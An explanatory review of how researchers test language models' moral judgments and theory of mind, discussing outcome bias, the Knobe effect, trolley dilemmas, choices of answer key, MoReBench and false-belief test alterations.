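Almeida and colleagues repeated two experiments on this by Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń. In one, each participant first estimated the risk of a bad outcome, then learned whether it had occurred. The first estimates were about the same in both groups, but those who learned of a bad outcome then thought it had been more likely. They also rated the character as more negligent, more to blame and more deserving of punishment. In the other experiment, participants saw both outcomes before answering, and the effects of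 the outcome were small, except on blame and punishment.

The researchers ran both experiments on four models from 2023 and collected up to 100 usable responses from each. The table shows how a bad outcome affected the ratings.

| | Negligence, one outcome shown | Negligence, both shown | Blame, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Higher | Slightly higher | Higher |
| GPT-4 | Much higher | No clear difference | Higher |
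| Claude 2.1 | Much higher | Higher | Much higher |
| Llama 2 70B | Much higher | Much higher | Much higher |
| Gemini Pro | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Gemini Pro gave fewer than 30 usable responses in each experiment, so its results are weak evidence. In the first experiment, the effects for the other three models ranged from 1.4 to 6 standard deviations, while the largest effect for people was 0.83. The contrast is smaller than these figures suggest, because a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's. The same change in the average rating is therefore roughly twice as many standard deviations for the models.

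GPT-4 looked unbiased about negligence when it could compare the two outcomes. In real life only one of them happens, so a tester who wants to know how a model would judge John should describe John and Paul in separate chats.

These experiments vary the outcome but not the character's beliefs, so they cover only half of the design in Grace's story. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also collected ratings of blame and punishment for negligence, but it varied the emotion induced in the model, not what the character knew. MoCa includes stories in which the character either knows or doesn't know something important, but its questions are about who caused the outcome, not who is to blame. None of these studies gives a model's ratings for all four versions of a story like Grace's, so they don't show how much a model blames someone for a failed attempt compared with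 an accident.

### When the moral verdict changes the intention

So far, the reader works out what someone intended and then judges them. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people's moral judgements can also affect what they think someone intended. In one version of his story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make money. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment instead, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

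Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park whether the chairman had harmed or helped the environment intentionally. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that 82% of the 39 people who read about the harm said it was intentional, compared with 23% of the 39 who read about the help. For a second pair of stories, about a lieutenant whose order affects his soldiers, the figures were 77% and 30%.

In both versions the chairman foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it, so people's answers about intention seem to depend partly on whether the result is good or bad. Almeida and colleagues note that many researchers consider this a bias, while Knobe argues that it isn't. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) points out that most legal systems tie guilt closely to intention. We may therefore want a model to judge intention without being swayed by how bad the result was, even if people can't.

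This matters to anyone who uses a question about intention to check the reasoning behind a verdict. If a model says that the chairman is to blame and that he harmed the environment intentionally, it may have inferred the intention from the blame. The tester can avoid much of this problem by asking two narrower questions, whether the chairman knew what would happen and whether he started the programme to bring it about. In both versions, the answer to the first should be yes and the answer to the second should be no.

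Almeida and colleagues gave the chairman's story to their four models. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered that he acted intentionally in every usable response about the harm and in none about the help. Llama 2 70B showed a weaker effect in the same direction. A benchmark that used the majority answer as its key would give the first three models full marks, although about a fifth of people disagree with the majority in each version. For a question like this, the tester should compare the full spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers.

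An earlier model resembled people less. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 always answered that the chairman deserved "a lot of blame" for the harm. But in 516 of 520 runs, it also answered that he deserved "a lot of praise" for the help, although he had said that he didn't care about helping.

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for the stage of training at which the effect appears. They had small open-weight models read 80 short stories, half with harmful side effects and half with good ones, and rate how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, though he knows it will kill babies and doesn't care. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that teaches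 a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The table shows how much more intentional the models rated the harmful side effects than the good ones.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

When 22 people rated 20 of the stories, the difference was 3.15. It was nearly twice as large for Gemma 2 27B and about half as large for the Llama and Mistral models.

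Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the effect, but it may instead have taught the models to use the rating scale, which revealed an association they had already learned from human writing. Models that haven't had this training are often bad at following instructions. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model gave average ratings of 5.59 for the harmful side effects and 5.35 for the good ones, about what we would expect if it picked numbers with little regard to the story.

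### Means, side effects and failures to act

The harm the chairman causes is a side effect because it does nothing to increase his profits. Harm can also be a means to a goal. Philosophers illustrate the difference with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. The diversion would save the five even if the side track were empty, but the push works only because the trolley hits the man. *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* notes that people judge harm used as a means more severely than harm foreseen as a side effect. They also think it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing.

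In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), the models treated the lever and footbridge cases differently, and their explanations mentioned intention and the wrongness of using a person as a means. But pushing someone also takes physical force, so a model with a simple rule against directly hurting people would distinguish the cases too. Such a rule is a realistic possibility, since Singh and colleagues found that 9 of 10 fairly small open-weight models prioritized avoiding direct personal harm over reducing total harm.

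Nie and colleagues tried to separate these influences. For the moral part of MoCa they took 62 stories from four psychology papers and had experts label each one for five features:

- whether the harm is a means or a side effect
- whether it requires personal force
- whether it would have happened anyway
- whether the act also saves the person who does it
- whether the person intervenes on the source of the danger or on its potential victims

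Twenty-five people then said whether the act in each story was permissible. The researchers measured a feature's influence by subtracting the share of "yes" answers for stories without it from the share for stories with it. If 60% of answers were "yes" when the harm was inevitable and 45% were "yes" when it was not, inevitability would have an effect of 15 percentage points.

People judged harm more acceptable when it was a side effect, but none of the models clearly did. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the first version of Claude judged harm much more acceptable when it would have happened anyway. People were less likely to approve of harm done by personal force, and among the models only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. People also judged an act more acceptable when it saved the person who did it, while GPT-4 tended to judge it less acceptable.

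GPT-4's verdicts matched people's on 42% of the stories, counting each as a yes, a no or ambiguous. This was the best result in the main comparison, but people were divided on 29 of the 62 stories, so a program that called every story ambiguous would have scored 47%. GPT-4 did better on the stories where people mostly agreed. Given one act that people approved of and one that they didn't, it would rank them correctly about 74% of the time. Nie and colleagues read some of the models' explanations and found that the larger models often stuck to one principle whatever the circumstances, which may partly reflect a bias towards inaction or towards answering "no".

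The models' lack of preference for side effects is weak evidence that they ignored the distinction. The 62 stories came from different papers, so the ones about side effects may also have differed from the rest in how many people were at risk or how much force the act required. Simply comparing averages doesn't correct for these differences.

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of these problems by constructing every combination of the factors it tests. It adapts the template method behind BigToM to build a benchmark called OffTheRails. Each scenario has eight versions, which vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or inevitable, and whether it results from an action or a failure to act. GPT-4 filled in the details of 50 scenarios, giving 400 items.

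In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which would close it to residents for a while. In the avoidable version, the park stays open if she does nothing. In the inevitable version, the city has ordered construction there anyway. In the versions about failing to act, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor doesn't stop it.

Fränken and colleagues tested 100 people, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on 10 of the scenarios. They asked whether the act was permissible and whether the person intended the harm. People and both models rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means to an end or was avoidable. Whether the harm was avoidable affected people's intention ratings more (0.33) than whether it was a means (0.19). The models' intention ratings matched people's less closely than their permissibility ratings did, because the models often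 gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating.

Unlike Nie and colleagues, they found that GPT-4 treated means and side effects differently. Their evidence is better because they used controlled versions, but the effect may depend on the wording, since the stories in which harm is a means include the phrase "as a means to". Noor's story also doesn't fit that label well, because the residents' disappointment doesn't help improve the park, whereas the man's body stops the trolley. GPT-4 had trouble distinguishing the two kinds of harm when it wrote both versions at once, so the researchers had it write them separately.

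Whether someone acted or failed to act had no clear effect in the predicted direction. If anything, people found it slightly more permissible to do the harm than to let a colleague do it. Fränken et al. suspect this is because refusing to interfere with another person's plan may feel different from letting a trolley roll on. A model that makes no distinction here matches people's judgments, but a tester who assumed the textbook effect without collecting human ratings would have marked it wrong.

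### Famous stories

The stories about the trolley, the chairman and Grace's powder have all appeared in many papers and textbooks, so contamination is likely. Almeida and colleagues raise this concern about their own results for the chairman story. New stories can end up in training data too. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which developers keep updating a closed model on newly published test items. The model then seems more sophisticated but reaches its answers the same way as before.

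But memorization can't easily explain all the uniform answers. The deception stories came from a paper that hadn't yet been published, and GPT-4 still gave the same answer every time in six of the nine versions.

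## Choosing the answer key for moral questions

Readers can work out where Lena thinks the violin is from what she saw, but careful readers who agree about what Rosa knew can still disagree about whether Rosa is to blame. To score a model's verdict, a tester therefore has to choose a standard, and each of the usual choices rests on an assumption.

| Answer key | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
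|---|---|---|
| Majority or average opinion | Most people are right, or close enough | People may be evenly divided or share a bias |
| The full spread of opinion | A good model reflects disagreement | A model can know what people think and still judge badly |
| An expert rubric, which lists points a good answer should make | Experts can say in advance what matters | A good answer may make points the experts didn't think of |
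| Another language model's judgment | That model recognises a good answer | It may have the same blind spots as the model it grades |

The first kind of key is very common. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 52 compared models' verdicts with some reference standard, often the judgments of paid online workers. Only 10 considered whether a verdict was reasonable even if it didn't match a particular reference.

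Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions and that combining their answers can produce nonsense. Suppose three people agree that Rosa is to blame only if she had a duty to check the jar and could have noticed the peanut butter.

| | Did she have a duty to check? | Could she have noticed? | Is she to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
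| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the rule that all three people accept. A model could match this answer key perfectly only by giving contradictory answers.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Many testers use people's average ratings as the answer key instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

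The researchers called this "just one anecdote". They warned that language models mostly reflect Western English speakers and tend to reduce many people's judgments to one typical opinion. They also found exceptions. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts that the result still raised hopes that models could replace human participants in such studies.

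Two sets of ratings can be highly correlated and still be far apart. Suppose people and a model rate how wrong four acts are on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Act A | Act B | Act C | Act D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Difference | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Whenever people's rating rises by 1, the model's rises by 0.5, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet the model's ratings are 1.75 points higher on average. People rate two of the four acts below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, meaning more acceptable than wrong, while the model rates all four above it.

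Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope and starting point. To measure agreement, a tester can average the sizes of the differences, which gives 1.75 here. Mean squared error, another common measure, averages the squared differences and so gives more weight to large ones. Here it is (6.25 + 4 + 2.25 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 3.4.

A model can also easily get a high correlation when the scenarios range from terrible to admirable. Suppose people rate four bad acts −4, −3, −2 and −1, and four good ones 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model that rates every bad act −2.5 and every good act 2.5 gives a murder the same rating as a rude remark, but its ratings have a correlation of 0.91 with people's.

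Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found both problems in real models. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how they compared 940 people's ratings of 60 situations with those of GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used. The correlations were again high, but in 52 of the situations the models' ratings differed clearly from people's. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

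One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings took 57 different values. Some of this difference is expected, because an average over many people can take almost any value and a single answer is usually a round number. But the models also gave the same score to situations that people rated very differently, which rounding doesn't explain.

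Three years after the first study, *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 144 scenarios, half of them newly written. The researchers compared the models' ratings, on a scale from −4 to 4, with those of 727 people chosen to resemble the US population. Ratings from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings and typically missed them by about one point (mean squared error 1.00). When the researchers split the human sample in half at random, the two halves' averages differed by only 0.23 points.

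GPT-5's ratings weren't significantly higher or lower than people's overall. That doesn't answer Grizzard and colleagues' objection, because a model that exaggerates in both directions will rate good acts too high and bad acts too low, and the errors will cancel out in the average. GPT-5's ratings had the highest correlation with people's, but those of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B were closer to people's actual ratings, with a mean squared error of 0.57. A tester who reported only correlations would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 as the better predictor of people's ratings.

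Average ratings are also a poor answer key if people found the question confusing. Dillion and colleagues make this point about the reworded scenarios that Schröder and colleagues used to challenge the 2023 result, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". It's hard to say how a model should interpret this scenario, or what people's average rating of it means.

### Whose opinion, and how divided?

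As with the chairman's story, a majority key hides how far people disagree. A tester who wants to compare the full spread of answers can use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. If 60% of people excuse Rosa and 40% blame her, but a model always excuses her, the distance is

½ × (|0.60 − 1.00| + |0.40 − 0.00|) = 0.40.

A distance of 0 means the model divides its answers in the same proportions as people do, and 1 means the model and people have no answers in common.

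*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's. The models matched people where people mostly agreed, but failed to reproduce the diversity of human judgments where people disagreed. The models also relied on a narrower set of values. An average over many easy cases could hide these differences.

The usual way to find a model's spread of answers is to ask it the same question many times. Dillion and colleagues asked each question 500 times in their 2026 study, and this was consistently among the worst methods. They generally got better results by asking a model once for the percentage of people who would choose each rating, or for the average rating and how widely the ratings would vary.

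But these methods test different things. A model could correctly estimate that 40% of Americans would blame Rosa without judging her itself. A model could also match the spread of opinion by blaming Rosa in four conversations out of ten and excusing her in the rest, but then the verdict given to someone who asked for advice would depend on chance. The spread of opinion is therefore a better answer key for testing how well a model predicts people's judgments than for testing the model's own.

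The tester also has to decide whose opinions to count. If 90% of people approve of something in one country and 10% in another, a pooled figure of 50% describes neither. Dillion and colleagues compared two models' predictions with survey answers to 36 questions about family values in 32 countries. The correlation with each country's average answers was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B, far below the 0.97 for the American scenarios. The choice of questions may partly explain the lower correlations, since opinions about family life vary less than ratings of assault and rescue.

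GPT-4.1's predictions were most accurate for the United States, Italy and Hungary, and least accurate for Japan, Greece and France. Llama's were most accurate for India and South Africa, but also poor for Japan and France. So the errors don't split simply between Western countries and the rest, and a model that is accurate for one country may be unreliable for its neighbour.

The language of the question can matter too. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by a research group at the Australian National University, ChatGPT and a Llama 2 model did no better than chance on a standard moral reasoning questionnaire in Hindi. GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. These are older models, but with any answer key, a low score in Hindi could mean that a model disagrees with Hindi speakers about morality or that it doesn't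 understand Hindi very well. Testers therefore need control questions in the same language.

### The same verdict for different motives

A model can agree with people about someone's character but disagree about why that person acted. Wu and Dreher investigated this in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), using a story from an earlier study. Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills a health insurer for treatment that patients didn't receive. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

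Each participant read one of the four endings and rated statements about Bauer on a scale from 1 to 6. Sixteen statements were about Bauer's character, such as being honest or loyal. Twelve were about motives, three each for duty, helpfulness, self-interest and hostility.

The human ratings came from two samples in the earlier study. The 125 people in the first sample read the story as something that had just happened in their own team, while the 742 in the second read it as something they had heard about afterwards. Wu and Dreher gave the same materials to five models and collected 200 responses per model for each ending in each version. They always told the model to answer as a person in Germany of a particular age, gender and student status.

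The models broadly reproduced people's ranking of Bauer's character. Correlations across the four endings ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 for the first version and from 0.75 to 0.94 for the second. But with only four averages to compare, a model can have a high correlation and still miss an important difference. Llama 3.1 8B, which had a correlation of 0.92 in the first version, rated Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08), whereas people gave ratings of 2.70 and 3.38.

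The table shows how much the average ratings changed in the first version when Bauer reported the fraud in any of the three ways instead of staying silent.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helpfulness | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
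| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought that a doctor who reported fraud was acting from duty, but was no more motivated to help others than one who kept quiet. All five models rated the reporting doctor as more helpful, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Similarly, in the second version, people's ratings of helpfulness fell by about 0.1 points when Bauer reported the fraud, while the models' ratings rose by 1.5 to 3.4 points.

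People rated Bauer as more hostile for going to the press (3.68) than for telling the compliance department (1.98) or saying nothing (2.06). The models' hostility ratings for going to the press ranged from 1.32 to 2.63. People seem to have suspected that a doctor who exposes a colleague in a national newspaper may want to hurt that colleague, a suspicion mostly absent from the models' ratings.

Wu and Dreher also found that each extra point in people's hostility ratings went with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, when the other motive ratings were the same. This relation was significantly weaker in four of the five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, but its results were less reliable because it gave every reporting doctor the maximum duty rating in two of the endings.

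Between the two versions of the story, the models' ratings of duty barely changed (by −0.06 to +0.07), while people in the second sample rated duty 0.34 points lower than people in the first. This doesn't show that the models overlooked the difference between seeing something and hearing about it later. The second sample was also about 16 years older on average and included fewer students, so something other than the wording may explain why people's ratings differed.

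Wu and Dreher caution that, because people and models rated motives and character together, the results don't show whether either worked out the motive first and then used it to judge Bauer. The models' ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the highest possible rating to all three statements about duty, which can weaken the measured relation between motives and character. The study covers only one story, and the size of the gap may have changed because all five models now have stronger successors.

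People's ratings may not be the right answer key here. The story doesn't give Bauer's reason for going to the newspaper, and a charitable reading may be as reasonable as a suspicious one. Still, a researcher using these models to predict how colleagues would see a whistleblower would get the ranking roughly right but miss much of the colleagues' suspicion.

### Scoring the reasons

Another approach is to score the reasons a model gives as well as its verdict. Kilov and colleagues had six models say which features of a case mattered morally, how much each one mattered and why, what to conclude, and what further information would help. Members of the public then chose the better of two answers for each of these skills.

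In the first experiment, which used 12 cases from published collections, no model did significantly worse than non-philosophers on any of the five skills. Four models did better at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human answers.

Kilov and colleagues suspected that the cases in their first experiment were too easy. Short moral stories usually leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" or "betray" that make it obvious what matters. For the second experiment, they used 12 new cases, removed the loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with many irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did worse than people at identifying the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them. Claude's result was equivalent to winning about 41% of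 comparisons.

The other three models did about as well as people. The comparison also favored the human answers, because the researchers chose the best of several human responses to each case but used the first response from each model.

Another weakness was that members of the public chose the better answer, so the key was still popular opinion, applied to reasons instead of verdicts. Professional philosophers' answers did no better than other people's, which could mean that philosophers have no special skill at this or that the raters didn't recognise it. Raters may also respond to how an answer sounds, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an earlier experiment in which people compared ChatGPT's moral explanations with those of undergraduates.

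An answer key of fixed verdicts also gives no credit for the answer "I need to know more". If a story doesn't mention whether Rosa saw her flatmate refill the jar, a good adviser would ask before blaming her. In the first experiment, four models did better than people at naming useful missing information, but the researchers had explicitly asked for it. Snoswell and colleagues found that only three of the 69 papers tested whether models could tell when they needed more information. Testers could write two versions of a case, one complete and one missing a crucial fact, and give credit for asking for more information only in the second.

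Snoswell and colleagues propose replacing the single right answer with a test of reasonableness. A model would pass if its verdicts stayed within an acceptable range, it gave adequate reasons that were the actual basis for those verdicts, it treated similar cases alike, and any mistakes were ones a reasonable person might make. This test accommodates moral disagreement better than an answer key based on majority opinion, but somebody still has to set the limits of the acceptable range.

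### MoReBench and its expert rubrics

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to score reasoning on a large scale in *MoReBench*. They recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 scoring criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act by itself. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point, and a second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma.

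A small invented rubric for Rosa's case shows how the scoring works:

- The answer notes that Rosa thought the jar held sesame paste (+3).
- It considers whether the allergy gave her a duty to check (+2).
- It accuses her of poisoning Karim deliberately (−3).

An answer that makes the first point, misses the second and avoids the accusation earns 6 of the 8 available points, or 75%. Because the rubric covers the reasoning, an answer that excuses Rosa and one that blames her can both score well. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good answers that reached opposite conclusions, and the scores did not differ significantly.

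The researchers then scored the chains of thought of 14 models. On average, these avoided harmful advice about 80% of the time but met less than half the criteria for logical process, which concern how an answer connects and weighs different considerations. (The main text gives 41.5% for logical process, but the figures for individual models average 47.9%.) GPT-5 scored 51.5% on logical process, Gemini 2.5 Pro 26.9% and the best model, a large version of Qwen3, 65.1%. Larger models weren't reliably better, and overall scores were almost unrelated to performance in mathematics or programming.

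A low score does not necessarily mean that a model reasoned poorly. The developers of closed models mostly provide summaries of the chain of thought, and a summary can leave out a point that was in the full version, which may have lowered Gemini's scores. Even the experts' good answers, at about 500 words, averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, possibly because a rubric with 20 or more criteria contains more points than anyone would put in a short answer.

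About 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Having 53 of them protects the answer key against one philosopher's unusual views, but not against assumptions that most English-speaking philosophers share.

### Models grading models

Chiu and colleagues used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to grade thousands of answers against more than 20 criteria each. On a sample that people had also graded, it scored about 76% on F1, a measure that penalises both crediting criteria an answer missed and overlooking criteria it met. GPT-5 scored 77% but cost about 80 times as much. The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other, so some of gpt-oss-120b's apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

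This use of a model is fairly modest, since people wrote the criteria and the model only checks whether an answer meets them. It's riskier to let a model decide which verdict is right. MINT Lab describes a study of everyday conflicts posted on Reddit, in which Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79% of cases, while a Claude model cleared the writer in 87%. If either model's verdicts were used as the answer key, the other model would look morally incompetent. The models' combined verdicts came close to the human consensus, so a panel of different models may be safer than a single judge, provided they don't all make the same mistake.

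Choosing the answer key becomes circular when models write the criteria, approve them and grade the answers. If every model assumes that a whistleblower means well, as the ones Wu and Dreher tested mostly did, a model judge may reward that assumption as good reasoning. Agreement between model judges won't reveal the error, so human graders need to check a sample of answers, including some that are fluent but morally obtuse.

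### Are language models bad at moral reasoning?

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MoReBench* made models look worse than they are. Lazar also worked on both of the sceptical papers by Kilov, Snoswell and their colleagues, so the two sides of this dispute overlap.

Their first argument is that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models wrote one analysis and lost points for whatever they left out. Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the human rubrics' content the models' rubrics contained.

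| Model | Human criteria covered by the model's rubric | Score for its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

The models can clearly identify many more of the relevant considerations than they mention in their ordinary answers. But the gap between the columns probably exaggerates the effect of the new task, because a rubric only had to make the same underlying moral point as the philosopher's criterion, while an ordinary answer had to meet the criterion as worded.

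Across 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the philosophers' rubrics. Many of the models' extra points were general advice about good reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions. The counts were nearly equal for points about consequences, harms and benefits, with 878 found only in the models' rubrics and 917 only in the philosophers'.

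Zhu and Lazar then checked whether the philosophers' criteria followed *MoReBench*'s instructions, which said that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without depending on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas as breaking this rule and rewrote them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, and gpt-oss-120b regraded the models' answers. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

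This is good evidence that the original scores depended heavily on wording, but weaker evidence that 89.3% is the right score. A more general criterion is usually easier to satisfy, whatever the quality of the answer. Models rewrote the criteria, reviewed them and graded the results, so the circularity problem applies at every stage. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% on the new version, about the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9%. Either small models reason about these dilemmas nearly as well as the best ones, or the revised test no longer separates good reasoning from adequate lists. Rescoring the weak, middling and strong answers that experts wrote for *MoReBench* would help decide between these explanations. If the weak answers also came close to 90%, the new criteria would be too lenient.

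*MoReBench*'s low scores therefore don't establish that models are poor at moral reasoning. Given a tidy written dilemma and asked to list what matters, even small models identify most of the considerations trained philosophers would include. It is less certain that models weigh those considerations well. Zhu and Lazar think their results support the view that they do, but accept that their method can't test whether a model's recommendation follows from its argument.

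Their reply also does little to answer the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, because the *MoReBench* dilemmas come with the relevant facts already selected. That experiment had only 12 cases and used models from 2025 or earlier, three of which did about as well as people. It is worth repeating with current models, several human answers per case instead of only the best one, and graders who don't know which answers came from a machine.

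## Checking whether models pass by recognising familiar patterns

A model can get the right answer without working out what anyone believes, even when the answer key is sound. In stories where someone moves an object while its owner is away, the owner nearly always looks in the wrong place. A model that has read enough of these stories could pass a false-belief test just by completing the pattern.

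### The bag of popcorn

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski posted a study called "Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models". In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. When GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a 99% probability. Kosinski concluded that it did about as well on such tasks as nine-year-old children.

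Later that month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on eight small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box. Each change removed the character's good reason for holding the false belief, but GPT-3.5 mostly answered as before.

| Change to the story | What GPT-3.5 said the character thinks | Probability |
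|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | The bag holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | The bag holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that it holds popcorn, and she believes it | The bag holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | The bag holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The cat is where John left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | The cat is where John left it | 97% |
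| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The cat is where John left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is where John left it | 99% |

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score, just as a machine that gets 100 questions like 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261 probably hasn't learned to multiply.

A few examples can't show how often a model fails, so Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested 15 models on six sets of questions in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints. The researchers wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories. On the original stories about moved objects, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time. It was right 83% of the time when the story was changed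 so that someone had told the character about the move, but on other changes it did worse than text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model.

| Change | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 94% | 69% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 71% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 67% | 0% |

The character knows the truth in all these altered stories, so a model that ignores beliefs and just gives the object's real location will get every one right. The older model may have been doing this some of the time, so its higher score on them doesn't show that it understood minds better than the newer model, which did better on Kosinski's test. A score on altered stories therefore means little without the score on the originals.

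The journal version of Kosinski's study, published in 2024, used a stricter test. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 tasks, each of which included control stories in which, for example, the character finds the container open. A model had to answer all 16 questions in a task correctly to get credit for it. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, so it could often tell when a character knew the truth, at least when the story made this plain.

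A tester who suspects that a model relies on familiar patterns can do five things:

1. Find out whether the model may have seen the questions in training.
2. Measure how well a program can do without following the story.
3. Change the stories, sometimes so that the right answer changes and sometimes so that it stays the same.
4. Give the same questions to people.
5. Compare the answer to each changed question with the answer to its original.

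### Has the model seen the questions?

Developers of closed models don't usually publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for test questions. Even well-known tests can end up in training data. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of benchmark tasks. If the training data is public, a tester can search it for each story's text. Otherwise, the tester can check whether the story was online before the developer collected the data, or give the model the first half and see if it reproduces the rest word for word. A model that can't may still have learned from the story.

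It's more informative to compare a model's performance on published stories and on new ones with the same structure, as Strachan and colleagues did. But a model that does equally well on both, as GPT-4 did in their study, could still have learned the plot they share.

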